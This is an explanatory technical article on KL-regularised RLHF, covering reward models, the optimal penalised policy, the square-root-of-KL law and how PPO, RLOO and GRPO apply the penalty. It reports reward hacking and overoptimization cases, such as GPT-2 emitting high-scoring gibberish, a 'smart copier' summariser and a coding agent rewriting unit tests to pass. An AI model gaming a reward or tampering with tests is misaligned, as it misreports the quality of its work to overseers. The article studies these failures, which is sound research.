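# KL-regularised reinforcement learning from learned reward models, and how overoptimization appears in small language models

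## How a language model is trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people prefer, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good response. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a numerical score. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and other developers did the same with their early chat assistants.

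A reward model only estimates human preference from a limited set of comparisons, so a language model that trains against it for long enough tends to find responses that score well but read badly. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Experiments are needed to find out how far training can go before quality declines and how much the penalty helps, and small models are useful for this because they take less compute to train.

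### From example answers to a reward model

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if the first token of a two-token reply has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.2 given the first, the reply has probability 0.1. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy π answers prompt x with response y.

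Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model that has only learned to continue text trains on example responses until it produces roughly the right kind of output. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posts' writers had added. They kept a frozen copy of the resulting model as the reference policy, π_ref, and started both the policy and the reward model from the same weights.

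Labelers then read a post with two summaries and picked the better one, producing a dataset of 64,832 choices. They made choices instead of giving scores because scores had caused problems in earlier work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, and found that the scores drifted during training and that two good labelers could use the scale quite differently. Choices are also noisy. Two researchers on the 2020 project agreed only about 73% of the time when judging the same pair of summaries, which limits how well any reward model can predict the next judgment.

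To make the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues gave the SFT network a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y). What ties this number to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns contests between pairs into scores. It sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

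where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the dataset.

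If the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.3, the difference is 1.2, and the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is σ(1.2), or about 0.77. If the labeler picks A, the loss is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26, and the gradient pushes the two scores further apart. If the labeler picks B, the loss is about 1.46, and the gradient pushes the scores together more than three times as hard as it would have pushed them apart.

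Adding 10 to both scores gives 11.5 and 10.3. The difference is still 1.2, so every prediction and every loss stays the same (in the first form of the formula, a factor of exp 10 cancels from top and bottom). The comparisons therefore determine the differences between scores but not their zero point. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, since labelers only compare answers to the same prompt. It also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because it raises every policy's average score by the same amount. Doubling both scores, however, would double the difference and raise the prediction from 77% to 92%.

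A raw reward of 3 has no meaning until researchers choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the human-written summaries had an average reward of 0. Ziegler and colleagues normalised theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the starting model.

### Updating the policy and measuring its drift

With a reward model in hand, the rest is a loop: draw prompts, sample responses from the policy, score them, update the policy, repeat. The update follows a policy gradient. For any sampled response there is a direction in which to move the network's weights that makes that response more likely, written ∇ log π(y | x). A policy-gradient method moves along it in proportion to how much better the response scored than some baseline b:

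update ∝ average of (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x).

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the baseline is their mean, 1. The update makes the first response more likely and the last less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing. The method uses only the scores, not the inner workings of the reward model, so a program or a person could supply them instead. It can reinforce only what the policy samples, so a policy usually reaches strange text in many small steps, through slightly less strange text. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. Their reward model scored only complete summaries, not individual tokens.

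KL divergence measures how far those steps have carried the policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y sampled from π of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If the reference policy gives each of two possible answers a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. The order of the two models matters because the average is taken over the trained policy's own samples. If the trained policy dropped the second answer, the divergence would be only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but swapping the models in the formula would make it infinite. The KL penalty can therefore be modest when a policy stops giving many of its old answers, but it is large when the policy produces text to which the reference policy assigns almost no probability.

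The penalty subtracts β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] from each response's reward, where the KL coefficient β sets its weight. The policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty has a closed form. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty both to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 6 nats for one writing task and 10 for another, with continuations of 24 tokens. At 10 nats, the log-ratio averages 10 on the policy's own text, and a log-ratio of 10 means that the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to produce that text.

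### What happens when the reward is pushed too far

The economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In RLHF, the measure is the score from the proxy reward model, which the policy is trained against. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

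Christiano and colleagues saw a version of overoptimization before the method was applied to text. They trained agents in Atari games and simulated robots by asking people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from only 900 comparisons, in under an hour. They normally kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the reward model captured part of the goal and the agent maximised that part. In Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score, and repeated the same volley over and over.

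Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and added the KL penalty. In one test, they replaced human judgment with a classifier that rated text as positive or negative, and trained the policy to maximise its score without the penalty. The policy answered different prompts with the same incoherent string of words, which the classifier scored at about +8.0 on average, or 99.97% positive. When they rewarded varied output instead of using the penalty, the policy produced different gibberish with the same score. Rewarding variety was not enough, and the policy needed a constraint to keep it close to natural language.

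Their summarisation runs went wrong in another way. The reward model learned the labelers' choices well enough, but those choices were a poor measure of what the researchers wanted. After 60,000 human labels, the policy had become what they call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred its output to the human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and some of them probably took copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

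Stiennon and colleagues responded by training and monitoring their labelers much more closely. People preferred the summaries of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. To test the effect of optimising further against a reward model, they trained a series of policies with different values of β against an earlier version of it, and had labelers compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference diverged from the reward model's prediction, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, so that higher scores went with worse summaries.

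At a KL divergence of 250, the highest in the experiment, summary after summary describes somebody who "stubbornly postponees" something and weighs the effects "thoghtwise", then closes with a plea for "halp". The summaries still convey the rough gist of the post, so this is a different kind of failure from the GPT-2 gibberish. The experiment showed the general pattern of overoptimization with real human judges, but their judgments were expensive, so it had few data points. Later experiments produced precise curves by replacing the judges with a second reward model.

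### Two things that overoptimization is not

Overoptimization resembles overfitting but is a different problem. A reward model that overfits its preference data predicts the comparisons it trained on better than fresh comparisons from the same source, and the usual remedies apply (Ziegler and colleagues went through their labels only once for this reason). Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, explains that in overfitting the training and held-out scores measure the same task on different data, whereas in overoptimization the policy does get better at the proxy, but the proxy stops tracking the goal. A reward model can therefore pass its held-out test and still fail in use, because the test pairs come from text that existed before policy training began and carry little information about text that only a heavily trained policy would write.

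The other related failure is exploiting a faulty test or program. For example, a coding agent can earn an undeserved reward by rewriting the unit tests until they pass. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats both this and the exploitation of a learned reward model as reward hacking, and traces both to a gap between the proxy and the goal. But it separates tampering with tests, tools or logs from exploiting the blind spots of a learned scorer. The distinction matters for repair because an engineer can find and fix a flaw in a test, while a reward model's errors are spread across its weights, with no single line to fix.

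Ordinary bugs cause a different kind of failure. During the 2019 work, a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so overnight the policy learned to respond to every prompt with sexually explicit text in fluent English. Because such a run correctly optimises the wrong reward, quality should fall from the first steps, without the early improvement that Stiennon and colleagues saw.

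### Learned rewards beside rewards checked by a program

Since about 2025, much of the reinforcement learning done on language models has used no learned reward. When a task has a checkable answer, a program can score it by checking, for example, whether a number matches or the tests pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that such a program gives the same answer the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run, and has fewer flaws for the policy to exploit than a learned approximation. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives much the same reason for training the language model Mellum 2 this way. Every prompt in the training set had a clear programmatic check, so the developers could do without a reward model, whose noise might overwhelm the training signal.

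*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model trained with both rule-based and learned rewards. The company used only rules for mathematics, code and logic, because it had seen reward hacking when it used learned reward models in large-scale training. It kept learned reward models for general helpfulness and safety. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, supplied the preferences for the 66,000 helpfulness pairs. The company used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

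Programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness, so training for it still uses a learned scorer, though the form of that scorer is changing. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a general move from Bradley–Terry models, which output only a number, to generative reward models, which write a critique before judging, often against a rubric (a list of explicit criteria). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company has dropped scalar reward models altogether. On hard-to-check tasks, the policy network itself now judges responses against rubrics, and it is trained on the judging as well as the answering. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) instead combines checked and learned rewards, ranking responses first by checked correctness and only then by a learned preference score. DeepSeek's new judge is still a learned proxy, although the company calls its scores highly robust. *A Cheap Verifier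 is Good Enough* (2026), which otherwise treats errors in the reward as tolerable, notes that rubric training depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

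## The KL-regularised objective and the policy it asks for

For a given prompt x, training tries to maximise the expected proxy reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = average over y sampled from π of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The coefficient β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset each additional nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. At β = 0.5, one more nat improves the objective only if it adds more than 0.5 to the expected reward. Doubling every reward score gives the same optimal policy as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward model.

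If a policy could assign any probabilities to the possible responses, J would have a single maximum, and a short formula gives the policy that reaches it. The formula is useful for studying overoptimization because any problem with this exact optimum comes from the reward and the penalty, not from PPO or a badly chosen learning rate.

### Deriving the optimum

Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. Written as sums over all possible responses, the objective is

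J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Take out a factor of −β, and write r(y)/β as ln exp(r(y)/β) so that everything fits under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln { π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }.

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

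Substituting π* into the previous line gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are identical, so J reaches its maximum, β ln Z, only at π = π*. The best policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

Lambert derives the result this way. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, instead uses calculus, setting the derivative of J to zero under the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. This derivation also shows that, at the optimum, the reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every response. A high-scoring response therefore gains probability until the penalty on it offsets its advantage in reward.

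For any two responses a and b, the formula gives

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β].

Only the difference in reward appears, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward model has no effect. Z also cancels, which helps because it is infeasible to compute for a language model. It is a sum over all possible continuations, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than 10¹¹² continuations of 24 tokens. Reinforcement learning uses samples to move the policy towards π* without computing π* explicitly. Because a network shares its weights across prompts, it may be unable to match π* on all of them at once.

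*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes the penalty, −KL(π ‖ π_ref), as the sum of two terms: the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its output is, and the average of ln π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses. The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards text that is likely under the reference model. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) note in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that a bonus for entropy alone is the special case in which the reference policy is uniform. A uniform reference gives a string of random tokens the same probability as an English sentence of equal length. This is why the attempted fix in the GPT-2 sentiment experiment, a reward for varied output, failed and produced varied gibberish.

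### From large β to small β, with three responses

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and π* approaches the reference policy. As β shrinks towards zero, π* concentrates on the highest-reward response among those to which the reference policy gives any probability, however small. Zhao points out that this condition excludes very few responses, since a neural language model gives almost every sequence a probability above zero, though sometimes a tiny one.

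Between those limits, a toy case shows what an imperfect reward does. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.01 | 3 | −1 |

The gold reward represents true quality. The proxy is right about the first two responses and badly wrong about the third, which the reference policy rarely produces. An ordinary held-out test would barely reveal the error, because the proxy would correctly rank about 95% of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy.

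At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three reference probabilities by exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(3) ≈ 20.1. That gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, which sum to 1.69, and dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. The same calculation at other values of β gives:

| β | First | Second | Third | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0 |
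| 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | −0.28 | 2.2 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 4.6 |

Proxy reward rises all the way down the table. Gold reward rises at first, peaks at about 0.37 near β = 1.3, and is roughly back to its starting value by β = 0.8. When the tilt is mild, most of the shifted probability moves from the first response to the second, where the proxy and gold rewards agree. The third response starts with almost no probability, but its multiplier grows much faster as β falls, from 4.5 at β = 2 to 20 at β = 1 and 403 at β = 0.5. It becomes more probable than the second response at β ≈ 0.59.

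So overoptimization appears here even with a perfect optimiser, no sampling noise and a KL penalty. A better training algorithm would only reach the gold reward of −0.28 more reliably, and a weaker one that stopped short of the optimum could well produce better responses. The penalty does limit the damage at any given β, but it doesn't distinguish mistaken high rewards from correct ones. It only discourages responses that are improbable under the reference policy, and the third response's inflated score is large enough to outweigh that.

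### Why the penalty runs in this direction

The penalty is usually KL(π ‖ π_ref), often called reverse KL. Lambert describes this order as having a practical advantage over KL(π_ref ‖ π) because training already generates samples from the policy, and their log-ratios are enough to estimate the divergence.

The usual penalty also discourages new responses, which matter more with a learned reward than the loss of old ones, because the reward model has had no training on them. Imagine a policy that samples from the reference model half the time and otherwise prints one string of gibberish to which the reference gives a probability of exp(−100). The usual penalty is about 49 nats. With the order swapped, the divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. It would stay there even if the reference made the gibberish a billion times less likely, because the average is now over the reference model's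 text, and the policy still gives that text half the probability the reference does. The swapped penalty mostly discourages a policy from dropping old responses.

The swapped version has no explicit solution either. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives its optimum in an implicit form,

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)),

where c is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three responses at β = 1, c comes to about 3.016, and the probabilities are 0.23, 0.14 and 0.62. The bad response gets 62%, compared with 12% under the usual penalty. The same β need not mean the same strictness under two different penalties, so the fairer comparison is at similar proxy reward. The swapped penalty reaches a proxy reward of 2.02 with a gold reward of −0.48, while the usual one at β = 0.5 reaches 2.07 with −0.28.

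The usual direction of the KL penalty does little to stop a policy from narrowing. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for reasoning, traces a loss of performance to policies that kept some valid lines of reasoning and discarded others. The training penalty barely changed when this happened, but the divergence with its arguments swapped rose sharply, and the paper recommends monitoring both.

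*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that reverse and forward KL both tend to give targets concentrated on a few responses when β is small or when many answers earn the same reward. The intuition that reverse KL causes the narrowing and forward KL would cure it comes from fitting a model to a fixed target, and the paper argues that it does not carry over to KL-regularised training, where the penalty also shapes the target. Under the formula for π*, two correct answers with equal rewards and reference probabilities of 0.29 and 0.01 keep their ratio of 29 to 1 for every β, so the penalty preserves the imbalance that existed before training.

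### Why reward rises with the square root of KL

Real reward models give a spread of scores, not three values. Suppose that the scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Multiplying by exp(r/β) turns the density of scores into something proportional to

exp[−(r − μ)² / (2s²) + r/β].

Completing the square shows that this is another normal distribution, with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + s²/β. The optimum therefore gains s²/β in proxy reward. Two normal distributions with equal standard deviations s and means a distance d apart have a KL divergence of d²/(2s²). Responses with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the two score distributions is also the divergence between the two policies. With d = s²/β,

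gain = s²/β and KL = s²/(2β²).

Eliminating β leaves

gain = s · √(2 KL).

With s = 1, half a nat buys a gain of 1, 2 nats buy 2, and 8 nats buy 4. Each doubling of the gain costs four times as much divergence. At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in one of their tasks, the formula puts the average response about 4.5 standard deviations above the starting mean, a score that the reference policy would reach about once in 260,000 samples. (If the spread differs between prompts, the relation still holds for averages over prompts, with the root-mean-square of s in place of s.)

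Researchers plot reward against the square root of KL for this reason. On that axis, a normally distributed proxy reward follows a straight line from the starting point. Against plain KL, the same data would flatten, which is easy to mistake for the policy running out of ways to improve. A straight proxy line also makes it easier to see where the gold reward diverges, though the shape of the gold curve depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

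For other reward distributions, the square root survives as a ceiling. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that no policy can gain more than σ√(2 KL) if the rewards are sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) has a short proof. It starts from a standard inequality, which says that the average of any function f under π is at most KL(π ‖ π_ref) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under π_ref. Take f to be λ times the reward measured from its reference mean, for some positive λ. The sub-Gaussian assumption caps the logarithm at λ²σ²/2, so

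gain ≤ λσ²/2 + KL/λ.

This is true for every positive λ, and the tightest version, at λ = √(2 KL)/σ, is gain ≤ σ√(2 KL).

The σ in this bound can be much larger than the ordinary standard deviation. In the three-response case, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 0.53 under the reference policy. Using that value for σ in σ√(2 KL) gives a predicted gain of 1.1 at β = 0.5, but the actual gain is 1.75 because one rare response scores far above the rest. A proxy curve that rises faster than a straight line may therefore mean that the policy has shifted towards a few outliers, whose high scores may or may not be justified.

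An exact expression also exists. The log-ratio at the optimum is r/β − ln Z. Averaging it over π* gives KL(π* ‖ π_ref), averaging it over π_ref gives −KL(π_ref ‖ π*), and subtracting one from the other removes ln Z:

gain = β · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)].

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) presents this sum of the KL divergences in both directions, called the Jeffreys divergence, as the true measure of how much reward the penalised optimum gains. At β = 1 in the example, the two divergences are 0.30 and 0.20, and proxy reward rises by their sum, 0.50. For normal rewards the two divergences are equal, which gives the square-root law again.

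### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. The formula for π* has the same form. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the reference policy as a prior over responses, exp(r/β) as the evidence that a response is good, and π* as the posterior.

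Rejection sampling is one way to sample from π*. Subtracting 3 from every proxy reward in the example leaves π* unchanged and makes the highest reward 0, so exp(r/β) is never above 1 and can serve as a probability. We draw a response from the reference policy and accept it with that probability, which at β = 1 is 0.05 for the first response, 0.14 for the second and 1 for the third. About one draw in twelve is accepted, and the accepted responses follow π* exactly.

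Training is another way to approximate the same distribution. The last line of the derivation showed that maximising J is equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ π*), and fitting a tractable model to a posterior in this way is called variational inference. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the target distribution may be wrong and that, separately, training may fail to reach it. In the three-response example, only the target distribution is wrong.

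β then sets the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update and a very weak one as treating the reward as absolute truth. Halving β squares exp(r/β), as though the same evidence had arrived twice, and going from β = 1 to β = 0.02 counts it fifty times over. With a Bradley–Terry reward, β = 1 has a natural meaning, because exp[r(a) − r(b)] is the predicted odds that a person prefers a to b, and the optimum multiplies the reference odds by exactly that. Nothing in the theory says that β = 1 is the best choice, however, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little help in setting such values. They also list the square-root relation, which Bai and colleagues had observed in RLHF runs, as something that the Bayesian view had yet to explain. The Gaussian calculation explains it at the optimum, but training runs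 pass through many policies that are not optimal for any β.

The paper argues against plain reward maximisation because it leads to collapse. Without the penalty, J is the average reward, and moving probability from a worse response to a better one always raises it. If one response scores highest, the best policy produces that response every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward would change this. Ties do not reliably prevent collapse in practice. Khalifa and colleagues gave a model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Many different texts earned the full reward, but the model still settled into mentioning Paris as often as possible. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. On this account, a KL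 penalty only counteracts the collapse and has to be tuned. Its method instead divides each reward by the policy's own probability of that outcome, so that the best policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that the divergence must be responsible for RLHF's success, because maximising reward without a divergence term leads to degenerate text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. This conclusion seems too strong, because the target π* depends on the reward as much as on the reference policy, and removing either would leave no useful target for training.

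### Objections to the Bayesian reading

When Korbak presented the argument in a post, several readers disputed its premise that collapse is bad. They argued that if the reward captures what people want, the model should give the best response, with no reason to choose at random among worse ones. Somebody who wants the shortest path through a maze does not want a random choice among the ten shortest. Where variety is useful, as when a model makes several attempts at one problem, the reward could include it, for instance by giving less credit to an attempt that resembles an earlier one. On this view, staying close to the original distribution is a stopgap for poor rewards and has no value of its own.

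Korbak replied that the reward model will not be perfect, and a Bayesian who knows this should not trust it blindly. Text written by people already reflects a good deal of human knowledge and values, so it is easier to build a reward model that only has to adjust that distribution than one that has to be right about arbitrary text. For learned rewards this seems the better argument, and it does not need the claim that collapse onto a truly best answer would be bad. Under this argument, though, the reasons for a large β get weaker as the reward becomes more trustworthy.

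When a model calls a search engine or talks with a person, part of the text comes from outside the model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for whole trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's interaction with its environment, and the formula has the same form. But the formula reweights everything in the trajectory, including what the environment supplies. An agent cannot change how likely a search engine is to return a good result for a given query, so its policy may be unable to match the posterior when the environment is random. The proof also does not establish whether an agent that acts in the world should aim for a distribution at all.

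The most practical objection was that none of this may matter much in short training runs. Any method that raises the reward while controlling how far the policy moves might be enough, and a well-tuned PPO could drop the KL penalty altogether because it already limits the size of each update. Korbak answered that such limits are themselves implicit KL penalties. But PPO limits how far each new policy moves from the previous one, so it controls only how fast the policy changes. Without a penalty tied to the starting model, the total distance from that model depends on when training stops.

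## How the training loop computes and applies the penalty

For each sampled response, the training loop has one score from the reward model and two log-probabilities per token, one from the policy and one from the reference policy. Implementations combine these numbers in different ways. Some common methods apply a different penalty from the one in the objective, and one applies no penalty.

### One update, step by step

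Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, give pseudocode for RLHF with PPO. Leaving out the details, one round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample a response to each from the current policy, token by token, until the response ends or reaches a length limit.
2. Score each finished response with the reward model, and subtract a fixed amount if it ran into the length limit.
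3. Record the log-probability of every token under the policy and under the reference policy.
4. Turn the scores and log-probabilities into an advantage for each token, which estimates how much better the response went from that point than expected.
5. Apply the policy-gradient update with these advantages, then start again with the new policy.

The training loop usually adds the reward model's score at the last token, while it applies the penalty at every token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. For example, if a three-token response scores 2.0, β is 0.1, and the log-ratios of policy to reference probability are 0.5, −0.2 and 1.2, the token rewards are −0.05, +0.02 and 2.0 − 0.12 = 1.88. The second token earns a small bonus because the reference policy gives it a higher probability than the policy does. The rewards sum to 1.85, which is the score minus β times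 the log-ratio of the whole response.

### How PPO, RLOO and GRPO differ

The three algorithms differ mainly in what they compare a response with, and in where they usually put the penalty.

| Method | Basis for the advantage | Usual place of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A value network's prediction at each token | In the reward of each token |
| RLOO | The mean score of the other responses to the prompt | In the reward of the whole response |
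| GRPO | The mean and standard deviation of all the prompt's scores | In a separate term of the loss |

PPO's value network is often an extra output on the policy network, and it predicts the reward still to come. If it predicts 1.0 before the first token of the example, and the rewards from there on sum to 1.85, the first token's advantage is 0.85. This estimate is noisy because it depends on everything later in the response. PPO can instead rely more on the network's next prediction. If the first token's reward is −0.05 and the prediction after it is 1.2, the advantage over that single step is −0.05 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.15. This estimate is less noisy, but errors in the predictions affect it more. A parameter called λ sets the mix between the two.

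RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) sample several responses per prompt instead of using a value network. If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, RLOO subtracts the mean of the other three scores from each score, giving advantages of 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, giving 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Both methods give every token in a response the same credit for the response's score.

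RLOO and GRPO give similar advantages at the original scale, but if the scores shrink tenfold to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, RLOO's advantages shrink tenfold too, while GRPO's stay at ±1.41. In units of the original reward, GRPO's effective penalty coefficient for a prompt is therefore β times the standard deviation of that prompt's scores. When a learned reward model rates all the responses almost equally, GRPO enlarges differences that may be mostly noise, and the penalty does less to counteract them.

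### The limit on each step and the penalty on total drift

PPO uses each batch for several small updates, so the policy soon differs from the one that generated the responses. To limit this difference, PPO computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled, and clips that ratio in the objective. With a typical clipping range of 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good token's probability rises above 1.2 times its old value, or a bad token's falls below 0.8 times. GRPO clips in the same way.

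Because the comparison used for clipping resets with every new batch, a token that starts at a probability of 0.10 can go to 0.12 in one batch and 0.144 in the next, and reach 0.62 after ten. The penalty against the reference policy still compares 0.62 with the original 0.10, a log-ratio of 1.8. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues write that clipping keeps optimisation stable, while the reference penalty counters reward hacking. They add that the trade-off between the two has had little study. The names can be confusing because one variant of PPO replaces clipping with its own KL penalty, measured against the previous policy. Brown and colleagues write that variant's objective with both KL terms, each with its own coefficient.

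With a fixed β, the final divergence depends on the scale of the reward, the learning rate and the number of steps. An adaptive β changes during the run to hold the divergence at a chosen target. Ziegler and colleagues used a simple controller to hold their runs at 6 or 10 nats. After each batch, they computed the relative error between the measured and target KL, capped it at ±0.2, and multiplied β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. If the target is 6 nats and the measured value is 9, the error of 0.5 is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes about 35 batches to double, so the policy can overshoot the target for a while. The controller uses no information about true quality, so if the target is badly chosen, the policy will be badly optimised even when the controller hits the target exactly.

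Some developers also periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. If each stage reached its optimum, k stages would multiply the original probabilities by exp(r/β) k times, which is the same as dividing β by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests this equivalence in RLHF runs. It held for the proxy reward, but the runs with resets reached a significantly higher true reward than those with a smaller β. The formula for the optimum can't explain that difference, so the true reward must also depend on the path training takes.

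### Estimating the divergence from samples

Programs estimate the KL divergence from the sampled tokens, mostly with one of two formulas that John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, set out in a blog post. With r = π_ref/π for a sampled token,

K1 = −log r and K3 = r − 1 − log r.

K1 is the plain log-ratio. Suppose that there are only two possible tokens, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the reference policy 0.25 and 0.75:

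| Sampled token | Policy | Reference | r | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −0.405 | 0.095 |
| Average under the policy | | | 1 | 0.144 | 0.144 |

Both averages equal the true KL divergence, because the extra r − 1 in K3 averages zero. This follows from r always averaging 1 under the policy (multiplying π by π_ref/π and summing adds up the reference probabilities). The extra term reduces the standard deviation here from 0.55 for K1 to 0.05 for K3. K1 takes either a positive or a negative value, while K3 is never negative.

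K3 is steady only when the two models are close. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. Using one sample per prompt, K1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and K3, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Occasionally the trained model produced a negative review that was far more likely under the original model, which made r enormous. K3 is unbiased in theory, and Amini et al. attribute its low average to numerical instability.

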